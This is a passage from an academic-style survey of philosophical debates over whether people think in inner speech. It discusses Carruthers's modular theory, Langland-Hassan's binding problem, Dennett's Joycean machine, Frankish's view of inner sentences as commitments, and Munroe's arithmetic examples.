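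However, he denies less than the interview's title suggests. He still believes that people make judgments and decisions, that they are conscious of their inner speech, and that conscious reflection affects what they do. When the multiplier says "sixteen hundred and ninety-two" and writes it down, she is conscious of the words but not of judging that the answer is 1,692. To know that she has made that judgment, she has to interpret the words and whatever else she is conscious of.

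Carruthers argues that we know our own thoughts by interpreting ourselves, much as we interpret other people, and he has an ingenious explanation for why we seem to know them directly. If someone tells you "I want to help you", you already have to work out whether he is sincere and whether he is being ironic. You would never finish if you also had to ask whether he had misread his own mind. On his account, our ability to read minds therefore has a built-in assumption that people know what they think, and we apply it to ourselves. Carruthers also argues that if we knew our own minds by some separate means, some disorders should damage self-knowledge and spare our understanding of others, or the reverse. He says that none has been found, and that autism and schizophrenia affect both abilities. Those two examples are weaker evidence than the missing disorders, since one condition can easily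 damage two separate abilities.

But his conclusion about inner speech depends partly on how he defines "thought". In the interview he uses the word only for attitudes that have no sensory character. An inner sentence has a sound, so it can't be a thought in this sense, whatever role it plays. Someone who believes that a sentence can play the role of a judgment will want to know why it can't be one.

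### Other ways for sentences to be thoughts

In *Thinking through talking to yourself* (2023), Munroe argues that an inner utterance can itself be a judgment or a supposition, depending on how the mind's monitoring of its own activity treats it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a sentence acts as a judgment when it comes with what psychologists call a feeling of rightness. Someone multiplying who says to herself "sixteen hundred and ninety-two" stops calculating and writes it down if it feels right. Otherwise, the same sentence is only a candidate answer, and she checks her work.

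This supplies the account Carruthers lacked in 1996 of what makes one inner sentence a judgment and another a fantasy. A defender of the communicative conception can answer that an earlier wordless judgment produced both the sentence and the feeling. That is easier to believe of "I've never liked that man" than of a line from the multiplication table, where nothing seems to come before the sentence.

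Munroe thinks that thoughts about whole numbers need language as their medium, but he doesn't say this of all thoughts. The philosopher Christopher Gauker goes much further and says that all conceptual thought is inner speech. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view, inner speech consists of silent events in the brain that are words of a natural language. On this view, the voice in the head is a separate auditory image that wrongly represents these events as having sounds.

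An ink mark and a sound can both be the word "dog", although they have little in common physically. Munroe has suggested that something is an instance of a word if a person's knowledge of that word guided its production. By this test, a brain event could also be an English word. Machery's objection doesn't defeat Gauker's theory, because Gauker doesn't claim that anyone can observe these words by introspection. He therefore needs other evidence that they exist, and he has to explain, without crediting chimpanzees with concepts, how they maintain alliances for months.

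The philosopher Nikola Kompa counts as inner speech any inner episode that substantially engages the speech production system, whether or not it is conscious. She rejects Mentalese, and she thinks that without it only the speech production system could give a thought both meaning and grammatical structure. She therefore counts any thought that has both as inner speech, even if it never gets as far as sounds. Levelt might describe some of the same events as speech at an early stage of planning, so the disagreement is partly about what to call them. It is also about whether people can have sentence-like thoughts while the speech system is idle. They presumably can if Mentalese exists, and Kompa's argument doesn't help answer that question because it assumes that Mentalese doesn't exist.

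### Sound and meaning in one state

If an inner sentence is a conscious thought, one mental state seems to have to represent both how the sentence sounds and what it means. In *Inner Speech and Metacognition*, the philosopher Langland-Hassan doubts that any state could do both. Philosophers call this difficulty the binding problem.

He first argues that inner speech always represents sounds, even when nobody is paying attention to them. In a 1966 experiment, people correctly recalled lists of similar-sounding words, such as "man, cat, cap, map, can", only about 10% of the time, compared with about 80% for lists such as "pit, day, cow, pen, sup". Similar meanings made only a small difference. Nobody had asked the participants to remember the sounds, so they were probably repeating the words silently and mixing up the ones that sounded alike.

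Only convention connects the sound of "Jones deserves justice" with Jones or with justice. A state that represented both the sound and the meaning would be like a symbol that meant two unrelated things every time anyone used it. Langland-Hassan also thinks that what a state represents depends on its causes and effects. He can't see how one state could have the effects of both a thought about vowels and consonants and a thought about what Jones deserves.

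Carruthers answers by comparing inner speech with vision. When you see a brown dog, your mind gathers its color, shape and kind into a single file on that object, and he thinks it builds a similar file on the sound and meaning of an inner utterance. Langland-Hassan points out that the brown thing you see is a dog, but the thing that sounds like "dog" is a word, not a dog. So the file would have to be about the utterance. It could record that the utterance has a certain sound and means that Jones deserves justice, but that would be a thought about a sentence, not the thought about Jones that we wanted to explain.

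This may not matter much for Carruthers's later theory, because a record of what you have just said to yourself is useful evidence when you are trying to interpret yourself. It is more serious for Munroe, because he wants the judgment itself to be a single state that represents an utterance as having a sound, a meaning and a likelihood of being true.

Bermúdez tries to avoid the problem by denying that inner speech represents sounds. He thinks it has a sound-like quality, as a written word has a color, but represents only what the words mean. But people use inner speech to judge rhymes. Bermúdez says inner speech could help with this without representing sounds. In a case that looks similar, we can tell that "filibuster" is longer than "pen", though neither word represents its own length. Langland-Hassan replies that we can judge their lengths because we see the words on the page, and that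 the best explanation of how we compare silent sounds is that inner speech represents them.

Another possible solution draws on a photograph of the Hollywood sign, which both represents the sign and contains the word "Hollywood". An auditory image of a word might likewise be an instance of that word. Gregory's *Introduction to the Symposium on Inner Speech* reports that Langland-Hassan finds several differences between the two cases but leaves open whether the idea could work if a thing counts as a word because of its function.

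In the earlier paper, Langland-Hassan holds that inner speech either represents only sounds or consists of at least two states that occur together, one for the sounds and one for the meaning. Gauker can accept two states, since he already separates the silent words from the auditory image. Other defenders of thinking in language would have to show that the state with the meaning is in English, and Langland-Hassan finds no argument for this in the theories he examines. They could also say that the two states together make up one thought, but then the state with the meaning shouldn't be able to play its role in thinking without the sounds.

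In *'What the…!' The role of inner speech in conscious thought*, Martínez-Manrique and Vicente imagine a chairperson who tells a speaker "no time", but could just as well have pointed at her watch. They think inner speech makes us conscious of our thoughts in the same way, and that an image would often do instead. This is plausible for a fragment such as "the meeting!", since a mental picture of the people waiting in the room would get you moving just as fast, but it is harder to think of a picture that could replace a number such as 1,410.

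## The view that sentences combine the outputs of separate mental modules

In 2002 Carruthers proposed that people have separate modules for thinking about space, physical objects, living things, other people and number, and that the language system combines the outputs of these modules. If he is right, some thoughts exist only as sentences of a natural language such as English, because nothing else in the mind can combine their parts. Carruthers had already suggested in *Thinking in language?* (1998) that language might be a lingua franca between such systems, in both conscious and unconscious thinking.

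The journal printed the 2002 paper with short commentaries by other researchers and Carruthers's reply, *Author's Response*. The commentaries contain many of the best objections to the theory.

### Modules for thinking

Fodor thought the mind's central systems were not modular. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), later theorists, including Carruthers, think the mind has modules throughout, and they use the word "module" more loosely. Carruthers's central modules work with concepts and produce beliefs. They may be less isolated than Fodor's modules, but each is largely innate, handles one subject and follows its own procedures.

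Suppose someone hides a toy in a rectangular room with one blue wall. A geometry module might produce the thought that the toy is where a long wall on the left meets a short wall on the right, while a module for the properties of objects might produce the thought that it is by the blue wall.

In an animal, both thoughts would go to a simple system for deciding what to do. This system takes the animal's strongest desire, looks for a belief of the form "if I do this, I'll get that", and checks whether the animal can do it here and now. It can string several such beliefs into a plan, so an animal with good modules can be pretty smart. But it can't merge beliefs from two modules into a new belief. Carruthers thinks this ability never evolved because merging takes a lot of computation and it isn't clear that animals needed it.

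### Joining two thoughts

People can talk about what their modules have worked out, so the language system must already receive the modules' thoughts. Carruthers supposes that it translates each one into a sentence, giving "The toy is where a long wall on the left meets a short wall on the right" and "The toy is by the blue wall". English grammar allows adjectives before "wall", so the language system can insert "blue" from the second sentence into the first, producing "The toy is where a long wall on the left meets a short blue wall on the right."

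This combination happens at Logical Form, so the sentence has English words and grammar but no sound yet. The language system has also resolved some ambiguities and linked each use of the word "wall" to a particular wall.

Neither of the original sentences states that the short wall is the blue one. Carruthers suggests in a footnote that the modules' thoughts refer to things the person can see, and that perception already represents the colors of the walls together with the layout of the room. But if vision has already combined this information, it isn't obvious why grammar has to combine it again. He would answer that a person who sees a short blue wall does not yet have a thought she can reason with. That's a fair distinction, but the toy example is unusually easy because both thoughts are about a wall the person can see, while a thought about a friend's jealousy and a thought about the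 tide have no such object in common.

The psychologist Dan Slobin objected that "a long wall on the left" is already an English way of describing a room. Speakers of some languages don't use left and right to locate objects, and would call the same wall the north wall or the seaward wall. Carruthers conceded this and suggested instead that the geometry module produces something more like a diagram, which children learn with effort to put into words.

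Slobin also pointed out that speakers of some languages would spread the information over several short clauses, roughly "There's a toy. It's by that wall, the long one, the blue one." If they can think about the toy's location equally well, fitting adjectives into slots can't be essential to doing so. Carruthers could appeal to the view of many linguists in Chomsky's tradition that all languages can express the same thoughts at Logical Form, but he would then need to explain how the separate clauses become one thought.

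### Sentences with no thought behind them

In Levelt's model, a speaker has a message before she has any words. Carruthers can't accept this for "a short blue wall on the right", because on his theory nobody can have that thought until the sentence exists. But he holds that each module's thought exists before its sentence, so Levelt's account can explain how that thought is put into words. Only combining the modules' outputs into one sentence needs a new explanation. Carruthers admits that he doesn't have a complete one, and adds that his opponents can't explain how a Mentalese thought is assembled either.

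Inserting an adjective is the simplest way to merge the outputs of two modules. The more complex sentence "She moved the toy because she was jealous" combines a thought about an object with a thought about a mind. "Although" would be just as grammatical here as "because", so something other than grammar has to determine which word is used.

In his *Author's Response*, Carruthers adds a "supposer", a system that uses language to combine ideas that happen to be active at the same time. For example, a child sees a banana, its shape weakly calls up the idea of a telephone, and the supposer produces "The banana is a telephone." The child's modules then infer that she can call grandma on the banana, that it must have buttons, and that it shouldn't squish when she squeezes it. She is likely to ignore the last inference.

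This is probably the best explanation of how a sentence can come before the thought. The sentence starts as a guess, and the child then decides what to do with it. The supposer could produce both "because she was jealous" and "although she was jealous", as long as something else in the mind can tell which is better.

### The cycle

The speaking half of the language system can turn a finished sentence into an auditory image, which the listening half interprets much as it would someone else's speech. This interpretation then goes back to the central modules, which produce further thoughts, and these can go into further sentences.

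Each module can use only its own kind of information, so the mind has to separate the kinds that a sentence combines. Carruthers suggests that it does so by building a mental model, a picture-like representation of the situation the sentence describes. The modules evolved to process sensory input, so they should be able to process a model that resembles it.

He thinks people can start this cycle by asking themselves questions. Someone who has lost her keys might silently ask herself, "Where was I when the phone rang?", which would start several modules searching. He doesn't know how the mind comes up with useful questions, and he suspects nobody else does.

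If each module uses only its own part of the sentence, something else must use the whole. In the toy example, this is the system for deciding what to do, which now has a single belief that picks out the right corner. For more complex thinking, Carruthers proposed a memory for facts of every kind and a faculty for finding the best explanation. He describes hunter-gatherers who, with very little formal teaching, track an animal from a few marks on the ground. They suggest what might have caused the marks, argue about whether this fits what they know of the animal, and look for more signs as they go.

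Two commentators, Rick Dale and Michael Spivey, objected that a faculty that can weigh any fact against any other is the opposite of a module. Carruthers agreed that he had given a misleading impression. He now hoped to build the faculty out of the standards people apply to what others tell them, such as whether it is relevant and fits what they already believe. People could apply the same standards to their own inner speech. The proposal, still only a rough idea in 2002, would also explain how the supposer's output is judged.

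### Sentences nobody hears

On Carruthers's theory, a sentence becomes conscious when it has an auditory image that the mind-reading module, which we use to think about minds, can form thoughts about. A sentence that stays at Logical Form has no such image, but it could still combine the thoughts of two modules. The person would then be thinking in English without knowing it.

Frankish doubted that people ever merge information from different modules unconsciously. Driving or walking down a busy street without paying attention may draw on several modules, but these activities are routine and don't seem to require merging information into new thoughts. When a task needs some creativity, people quickly start thinking about it consciously. Solutions that pop into the head look like better evidence for unconscious merging, but Frankish suggested that new combinations go straight into inner speech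 unchecked. Much inner speech is nonsense, and we notice the good combinations and forget the rest.

He also saw no reason for a second, silent loop to evolve when inner speech already provides one. Carruthers answered that Levelt's model also has two loops, since speakers can monitor what they intend to say before putting it into sounds. He added that people who sleep on a problem sometimes wake up with the solution, although they haven't been thinking about it consciously.

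A night's sleep might equally help by making people forget a bad approach. Frankish seems to have the stronger argument here, and Carruthers said he did not rely on the claim. Dropping it would leave a simpler theory, on which people combine the thoughts of different modules only in inner speech.

### Why grammar and not pictures

A mental picture of a short blue wall combines length and color without words. Carruthers replies that vision only sends information to the central modules, while language also receives information from them. He says a picture that combines the outputs of several central modules must have started as a sentence, unless it is a memory.

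This is hard to reconcile with Carruthers's other claims. Following Kosslyn, he holds that the mind can send the concept of the letter "A" back through the visual system to produce an image of it. He also accepts that a single module can generate an image. So the visual system does receive input from concepts, and Carruthers needs another reason why two modules can't contribute to the same image.

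The commentators Thomas Wynn and Fred Coolidge described blacksmiths, who combine the color of the hot iron, the sound of the hammering and the feel of their grip, but struggle to explain how they do it. Carruthers agreed that images help to coordinate this sort of skill. The skill isn't a clear counterexample to his view, because color, sound and touch all come from the senses, and he never denied that people can combine sensory information without language. A better argument for the role of grammar is that a picture has no obvious way to show "because" or "unless".

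The anthropologist Scott Atran, taking up an idea of Dan Sperber's, asked why the mind-reading module couldn't combine the outputs instead of sentences, since it has to represent people's thoughts about every subject. Carruthers replied that this module often has to guess at a person's own thoughts, as confabulation suggests, so it can't have regular access to what the other modules produce. He also argued that predicting other people would require merged thoughts only if those people already had them, whereas speech gave our ancestors a separate reason to merge thoughts, because "the long blue wall" is quicker to say than two sentences.

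### The argument from archaeology

Carruthers takes his historical evidence from the archaeologist Steven Mithen. Early humans hunted, survived in harsh tundra, and made stone tools that were difficult to produce. According to Mithen, they didn't make different weapons for different game or carve tools from bone and antler, though they could have done both by combining what they knew about animals with what they knew about toolmaking. They also left no body ornaments to mark social identity, and no figurines that were half man and half lion. All of these appeared with modern humans, who Carruthers thinks acquired language with full grammar about 100,000 years ago.

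He then poses a dilemma for anyone who thinks that something other than language does the combining. If this general ability came before language, early humans should have left signs of it. If it came with language or afterwards, it had only about 20,000 years to evolve before modern humans began to spread around the world, and it is hard to see why two such abilities would have evolved when one would do.

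The argument is suggestive, but the dates are uncertain. Carruthers notes that some of the evidence for when language appeared relies on assumptions about what language does for thinking, which makes that part of the argument circular. Wynn and Coolidge add that people were making hand axes with three-dimensional symmetry at least 300,000 years ago, which in their view required coordinating shape with spatial information. Much of the case also rests on what has not been found, so a new find could change it.

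Even if the dates are right, language may have mattered in another way. Hampton, in *Language's role in enabling abstract, logical thought*, argues that language lets people develop and pass on general knowledge and methods of reasoning. A group that could explain things to its children might start making antler tools within a few generations, whether or not its members thought in words.

### Whether there are central modules

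Carruthers calls modularity one of the large assumptions he asks readers to accept, because without central modules there would be nothing to connect. *Moderately Massive Modularity* describes positions ranging from Fodor's view that the mind has a few modules, for perception, language and movement, to the evolutionary psychologists' view that modules make up most or all of the mind.

Carruthers's main argument is that if thinking is computation, a mind that had to consult everything it knew before drawing each conclusion would never finish, so the mind must consist of parts that each use only a little of its knowledge. He borrowed this argument from Fodor, but Fodor was sure that central thinking does range over everything a person knows. He concluded instead that psychologists should stop trying to explain central thinking as computation for the foreseeable future.

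The argument shows that each step of thinking has to ignore most of what the person knows, but not that the mind divides its work by subject, with one part for animals and another for people. Carruthers also said that nearly everyone in artificial intelligence took modularity for granted. That is no longer much of a reason to accept it, because today's language models answer questions about physics, animals and people though nobody built a separate module for each subject. These models did learn from language, however, and Carruthers might argue that this is what lets them combine subjects.

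He has some direct evidence too. Very young infants have expectations about how objects move. A twin study suggested that genes account for about three-quarters of the differences in three-year-olds' mind-reading ability, and that these genes are largely different from those behind verbal intelligence. The study is decent evidence that mind-reading is partly innate and partly separate from language, but it doesn't show that the ability works in isolation from the rest of what a child knows. Villena (2023), in *Massive Modularity*, still asks whether the hypothesis describes the mind or is only a method for discovering things about it.

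### What counts as joining

The philosopher Philip Robbins argued that Carruthers's theory fails however he defines "combining information". If it means having a thought whose concepts come from different subjects, a single module already does it. The thought "The toy is by the blue wall" would count, because it includes concepts of a color, a spatial relation and a toy. A mind-reading module also combines subjects in this sense, because it has to represent people's beliefs about anything, including snow and lunch.

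If combining outputs instead means drawing a conclusion from the thoughts of two modules, the language system has to reason. Robbins thinks reasoning is a different job from speaking.

Carruthers accepts that he means drawing conclusions, but says the language system needs to do only a little of it. Anyone who understands English can get from "John ran quickly" to "John ran", and he says most linguists credit this to knowledge of the language. Putting "blue" and "short" together is a similarly small step. This is a good reply in the case of the toy, but it also shows how little the language system contributes, because most of the reasoning still has to come from the modules and from whatever judges the supposer's guesses.

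Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal objected that a language system with input from every module is no longer a module itself. Carruthers answered that a module can take in information from anywhere, as long as it uses only its own limited store of information to process that input.

Many commentators offered examples of people combining information without words. Hampton described an athlete who has to guess what an opponent is about to do while also judging the speed of the ball, much too quickly to put either into words. Carruthers replied to such examples that he meant only the merging of beliefs and desires from the central modules before they reach the system for deciding what to do. His claim doesn't limit what can be combined in perception and movement. But guessing an opponent's intentions seems to involve the mind-reading module. Carruthers would probably have to say that the athlete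 uses the guess first and the ball's speed second, without merging them.

Hampton also observes that language often fails to connect subjects even when we have plenty of words for them. For example, a psychiatrist can tell a patient that nothing is physically wrong with her and then cure her with a drug that acts on her brain. Carruthers can accept this because he claims only that language is needed to connect subjects, not that it always succeeds. He suggests that some combinations are especially hard because they conflict with an assumption built into one of the modules.

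### Whether the sentence is the thought

Slezak (2002), in *Talking to ourselves: The intelligibility of inner speech*, objects that all this could be true without any thought being in English. Experiments might show that people need language to combine certain kinds of information without showing that the sentence carries the resulting thought.

He is right about the experiments, but the mechanism would answer the separate question if it were correct. By Carruthers's own test, a sentence is part of a thought when nothing else present carries the same content and could serve the same function. In his account, the sentence about the toy meets this test. He therefore needs evidence for the mechanism itself, not only evidence that people do badly without words.

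Slezak also thinks the whole idea rests on an illusion. Like Machery, he denies that hearing sentences in our heads shows that our thoughts are made of them. Sentences seem suitable as vehicles for thought because we can read them, but nobody inside the brain reads them. He quotes the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who denied that it makes sense, in general, to ask what we think "in".

Carruthers replies that the theory needs no inner reader, because other mental systems use the sentence just as they use speech that is heard. The charge of illusion also doesn't apply to Logical Form, because nobody can hear a sentence at that level and be misled into believing in it that way.

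But Carruthers adds that it hardly matters to him whether inner speech resembles hearing or consists of complex Mentalese descriptions of heard sentences. This is a large concession, because if the brain event is a Mentalese description of an English sentence, his opponents can say that Mentalese carries the thought.

The psychologist Nick Chater asked whether Logical Form was just another name for Mentalese. Carruthers answered that Mentalese would be the same for everyone, while Logical Form contains the words of a particular language. A Russian speaker and an English speaker would therefore use different mental representations to think the same thought about the blue wall.

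Logical Form may also leave out part of what a person thinks. "He saw the book in the window and bought it" doesn't specify whether he bought that copy or another one. Carruthers says that other systems settle such questions when necessary. But then the complete thought includes something that isn't in the sentence, and Fodor exploits this weakness in his argument from explicitness.

### What would refute it

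Carruthers's main direct evidence comes from experiments in which adults had trouble using color and room shape together while repeating speech. Rice (2011), in *Massive Modularity, Content Integration, and Language*, argues that Carruthers's data don't support the theory on either of two readings, and that the modules' outputs are combined outside the language system.

Carruthers suggests other tests that could count against his view. Researchers could block people's use of language while they solve problems that draw on other pairs of modules, such as those for animals and physical objects. They could also test people who have lost all grammar through brain damage. If these people can still combine information from different modules, then either language isn't what combines it or the supposed modules don't exist. He warns against using mind-reading in the experiments that block language,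 because mind-reading probably relies on language anyway.

He has several ways to defend his view if these tests go against it. He can say that people used one piece of information and then the other, which is how he explains fish and chickens that seem to combine the two kinds. Giorgio Vallortigara and Valeria Anna Sovrano complained that he could say this about anything an animal did. He replied that theories can really differ even if scientists can't yet test the difference. If someone with severe aphasia succeeds, a defender can suggest that Logical Form has survived the loss of speech and comprehension. Varley and Siegal admit that this would be difficult to check.

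Some of his other predictions are riskier. He expects people whose language has no words for left and right, or any other way to describe locations relative to the speaker, to fail the colored-wall test when disoriented. He also expects young children to pretend creatively only with kinds of things they can name. It would count against his view if a toddler pretended a banana was a telephone before she had a word for telephones.

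## The view that words are tools and commitments within longer reasoning

Someone can accept that each thought is wordless and still hold that words are part of a longer piece of reasoning, such as multiplying 47 by 36. This middle position assumes much less than Carruthers's theory of modules, and it is compatible with people thinking in Mentalese. But its defenders have to show that words help lead from one thought to the next, and that this makes them part of the reasoning rather than just an aid to it.

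### From talking aloud to talking silently

The position goes back to the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who was among the first to study inner speech systematically. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had noticed that young children often talk aloud to themselves, which psychologists now usually call private speech. In an example from Scientific American's *Getting to Know the Voices in Your Head*, a toddler playing with Legos might announce what he plans to build. Vygotsky thought that children pick up this habit from conversation. A parent says "now find a long one", later the child says it aloud to himself, and eventually he says it silently. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes inner speech in Vygotsky's account as the endpoint of a process in which conversation with other people gradually moves inside.

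The age at which children develop inner speech fits this account. According to Munroe (2023), in *What's So Special About Reasoning?*, children use inner speech consistently only from about age six or seven, which is years after they start talking.

Vygotsky's own experiments are less helpful to this view. Children talked to themselves far less when nobody could understand them, for instance when they were among deaf children or speakers of another language, or in a room so noisy that it drowned them out, according to *May 2021* (2021), a newsletter post about his book. Vygotsky took this to show that young children don't yet separate talking to themselves from talking to others, which supports his account of where private speech comes from. But the result fits poorly with the idea that they were using the talk to think, because a child who needs to talk his way through a puzzle should need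 to do so in a noisy room too. The post adds that Vygotsky described his methods only roughly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Gregory has questioned the evidence.

Later studies are more relevant. Researchers in Vygotsky's tradition found that children talk to themselves more when a task is harder, and Carruthers reports that the children who talk most tend to be the most successful. The same may be true of adults. In *Private Speech Amount Positively Predicts Memory Performance in Young Adults* (2023), people instructed to talk to themselves did better the more they talked. But these are correlations, and a child or adult who cares more about the task may both talk more and try harder. The studies of children also don't show whether speech only helps a child acquire a skill or continues to help control what an adult does.

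### Words as notes

Andy Clark thinks adults go on using words as tools. His 1998 chapter *Magic words* puts words in the same class as maps, compasses and slide rules. He has also compared language to a pair of scissors, a comparison the philosopher Wheeler takes to mean that language adds to the brain's abilities without changing its basic ways of representing things.

Writing is a more useful comparison. People write down a phone number to remember it, but they also write to work out what they think. Clark, in *Language, embodiment, and the cognitive niche*, says that inner speech can resemble this second kind of writing, in which the writer's reactions to her own words help shape the thought. Someone drafting a letter of complaint may see from her second sentence that she is angry about how the company spoke to her, not about the delay. She wasn't copying down an existing thought, because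 she only realized this as she wrote. Once an argument is in words, she can also check it for weak steps.

Clark uses two experiments with chimpanzees to argue that symbols can help simply by being easy to perceive. In one, a chimpanzee called Sheba had to point to one of two plates of treats, and another chimpanzee, Sarah, got whatever Sheba pointed to. Sheba kept pointing to the bigger pile and losing it. Then the experimenters covered the treats and put numerals on the lids. Sheba, who had learned some numerals, pointed to the smaller number and kept the larger share. She could tell how much was on each plate without being tempted by the sight of the food.

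In the other experiment, chimpanzees learned to match one plastic token to pairs of identical objects and a different token to pairs of unlike objects. After the tokens were removed, they could recognize that a pair of matching cups and a pair of matching shoes had something in common. Chimpanzees without this training seem unable to do this. The experimenters guessed that the trained animals recalled an image of the token for each pair and noticed that the two images were the same, which is a much easier comparison. If so, the image of a symbol was part of the reasoning without being translated into a richer code. But nobody observed the images. The training may simply have taught the animals to pay attention to sameness, in which case the tokens helped them learn but were not part of their later reasoning.

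For exact numbers, Clark goes beyond the middle position that words are tools and treats the number word as part of a single thought. Most people can picture two things but not ninety-eight. Following the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, he holds that they think about 98 partly by using the number word, which they know names the one quantity between 97 and 99.

### Dennett's Joycean machine

Daniel Dennett denies that the brain contains a "Central Meaner", his name for a figure inside the head who already knows what she means and uses inner speech as a notepad. In a summary of his book *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett (1993) describes many specialized circuits that work at the same time and produce fragments of narrative, most of which have only a brief effect. A "virtual machine" in the brain promotes some of these fragments, one after another, to a larger role. A virtual machine exists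 only as a pattern of activity in other hardware, like a laptop program that behaves as an old games console would.

The brain's hardware does many things at once, but the virtual machine does one thing at a time and runs on sentences. Dennett named it the Joycean machine after James Joyce's stream-of-consciousness writing. A sentence comes to mind and sets off many circuits, which jointly produce the next sentence. In Levelt's account, a speaker has a message before she has any words. Dennett is tempted by nearly the opposite view. As Clark describes it, words become active more or less at random and help determine what the speaker ends up saying.

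Dennett suggests that people first built this machine by talking to themselves. An early human, alone, might have asked aloud where he had left his spear and then heard himself answer. Keith Frankish, quoted in Mind Matters' *Did the Human Mind Originate in Telling Ourselves Stories?* (2020), says that such talk helped coordinate different brain systems and improved self-control, so it became a habit and later went silent. In *Evolving the Linguistic Mind* (2010), Frankish adds that people regulated the talk with skills they had first developed for arguing in public. It is hard to see what evidence could confirm this appealing story.

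Carruthers takes Dennett to be saying that structured, concept-using thought arrived only with language, and that children absorb it from the culture around them. He objects that this underrates creatures without language. He mentions chimpanzees' alliances, and also bands of males that set out quietly for a neighboring group's territory, apparently to kill males or capture females. He also thinks the mind's central modules are older than language and already work with concepts.

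Dennett credits animals with a good deal of intelligent thinking. Carruthers is unimpressed, because Dennett, like Davidson, is an interpretationist. Carruthers wants to know whether a chimpanzee has thoughts with separate parts, and he thinks Dennett is committed to saying it doesn't.

The chimpanzees are a problem for the claim that language brought the first structured thoughts, but not for the Joycean machine. They may have concepts and plans while only people reason by saying one sentence after another. The modules are even less of a problem, because a virtual machine has to run on something and modules that handle concepts would make good hardware. Carruthers's cycle, in which a silent question such as "Where was I when the phone rang?" sets several modules searching, looks a lot like a Joycean machine with more capable parts.

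### A party invitation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, from a 2018 chapter, Frankish's example of how such a machine might solve an everyday problem. A woman is deciding whether to accept her colleagues' invitation to a party. She asks herself a smaller question, "What will it be like?" Automatic processes recall earlier parties with the same people and predict that Henry, an annoying colleague, will be there. If this matters enough to her, she says to herself, "Henry will probably be there." Another automatic process then estimates how much effort it would take to put up with Henry. The estimate is discouraging, and she concludes, "I can't face that; I won't go."

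Nearly all the processing is automatic. On Frankish's account, though, automatic processes are good at small problems, and she needs the sentences to break the large problem into smaller ones. He thinks the sentences are part of the thinking because they are critical to the decision.

A believer in Mentalese will say that the person in Frankish's example must have wondered what the party would be like before she could put the question into words. If that wordless question could have started the search through her memories, the sentence wasn't needed. Frankish's account therefore requires the automatic processes to respond to the sentence and not to whatever produced it. That could be true, for instance if a question in inner speech reaches parts of the brain that its wordless source can't, but the example doesn't establish it. A mental picture of Henry standing by the drinks also might have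 worked as well as the sentence about him.

### Sentences as commitments

Frankish also thinks that some inner sentences are commitments. By saying "I won't go", she can commit herself to acting and reasoning as if the matter were settled; she need not be reporting a decision she has already made. She then turns down a lift, looks for a film to watch and stops thinking about Henry. She can do the same with factual sentences. If she accepts "Henry will be there", she uses it as a premise even if she still has some doubts. Frankish's view differs here from the one in *Thinking through talking to yourself*, where a sentence has to feel certain enough before it acts as a judgment.

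Frankish gets the idea of words as commitments from ordinary speech. Someone who tells her colleagues that she will come owes it to them to turn up. He treats inner speech the same way, so that silently saying "I will go to the gym today" creates a kind of obligation to oneself.

Geurts (2017), in *Making Sense of Self Talk*, asks what communicating with yourself could mean, since you already know whatever you would tell yourself. Geurts's answer is that self-talk is mainly for making commitments. But Jorba, in *Do we know what we think before saying it to ourselves?*, reports the criticism that this account doesn't work well for questions or assertions. For example, asking yourself "What will it be like?" commits you to little, except perhaps to looking for an answer.

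Commitments to oneself are also odd, and they can be weak, because the person who makes one can release herself from it whenever she likes. She will stick to "I won't go" only if she wants to be consistent, or at least doesn't want to reason it through again, and those desires needn't be in words.

Frankish could accept this. A signature on a contract also has its effect only because of what the parties and the courts are disposed to do, and nobody concludes that the signature merely describes an agreement. But a contract stays in force after the signing, and her commitment likewise outlasts the sentence, so although the sentence may create the commitment, something else has to sustain it through the evening.

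### A number held in memory

Munroe's argument about the stored 1,410 gives words a role in reasoning that is harder to dismiss. He bases his claim that the woman keeps only the sound of the number on the psychologist Alan Baddeley's theory of working memory, the mind's short-term workspace. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory holds that a person can retain a short series of words or numbers by silently repeating it before it fades, but that working memory stores only sensory representations. She can't add a sound to 282, so she has to interpret her inner speech before she can go on, and Munroe concludes that the speech is essential to her reasoning.

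She is like someone reading back her own note, or perhaps like a language model whose later computation uses a result from its chain of thought. Munroe thinks the same is true of much other reasoning that requires people to hold on to an intermediate conclusion.

The doubtful step is the claim that she stores only the sound. In Carruthers's later theory, the mind can bind concepts into the images it keeps in working memory. If the number stays bound to the sound, she does not need to reinterpret the sound. The sound might still keep the number from fading, but Munroe would need a different argument to show that.

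The conclusion is also too broad. She could have written 1,410 on an envelope or pictured the digits, so speech is essential only to the way she did the sum. *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* compares 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. Those with little did worse on a test of verbal working memory, as we should expect if inner speech is a good way to store words but not the only one.

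### Essential to the reasoning or part of it

Inner speech, like oxygen, could be essential to her arithmetic without being part of it. The words could also be part of how she did the sum even if she could have worked it out on an envelope instead, just as a bolt is part of a bicycle even though a different bolt would have held it together. Whether she could have managed without the words therefore doesn't settle whether they were part of her arithmetic.

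Munroe offers a better test by comparing an abacus with a pocket calculator. Kaori multiplies 15 by 6 on an abacus. She works out the partial products, 30 and 60, and adds them by moving the beads, without also adding them in her head. On a calculator she would press keys and read "90". She would need the calculator just as much to get the answer, but she wouldn't have carried out the steps, and she would believe the answer because the calculator displayed it.

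People who calculate on an imagined abacus tend to make the same kinds of mistakes as people with real ones, and they can describe the positions the beads pass through on the way to the answer. The imagined beads are part of their calculation, and Munroe argues that Kaori's real beads are part of hers. If she makes a mistake while multiplying 75 by 23, and a gust of wind blows the beads into the right position when she isn't looking, she ends up with the correct answer, 1,725. But she hasn't reasoned well, because she did the addition on the abacus and got it wrong.

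One objection is that Kaori's reasoning doesn't include the beads, because she sees where they are and everything after that happens in her mind. Munroe answers with the example of a boy who adds 7 to 25 by counting silently up from 25. His knowledge of how English number words sound helps cause his belief that the answer is 32, but it doesn't help justify that belief. So the mental states that immediately produce a belief needn't be the ones that justify it, and Kaori's perception of the beads could likewise help cause her belief without justifying it. This answers one argument for excluding the beads from her reasoning, but it doesn't show that they are part of it.

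Inner speech is already in the head, but a believer in Mentalese can raise the same objection, that the person adding hears the inner words, interprets them and does the adding in Mentalese. In that case the words are a store, unlike the moving beads. They would be more like the beads if she added by running through the words themselves, as in "fourteen ten, sixteen ten, sixteen ninety-two". Munroe thinks exact arithmetic does operate on number words, but then the words carry individual thoughts, which the middle position doesn't require.

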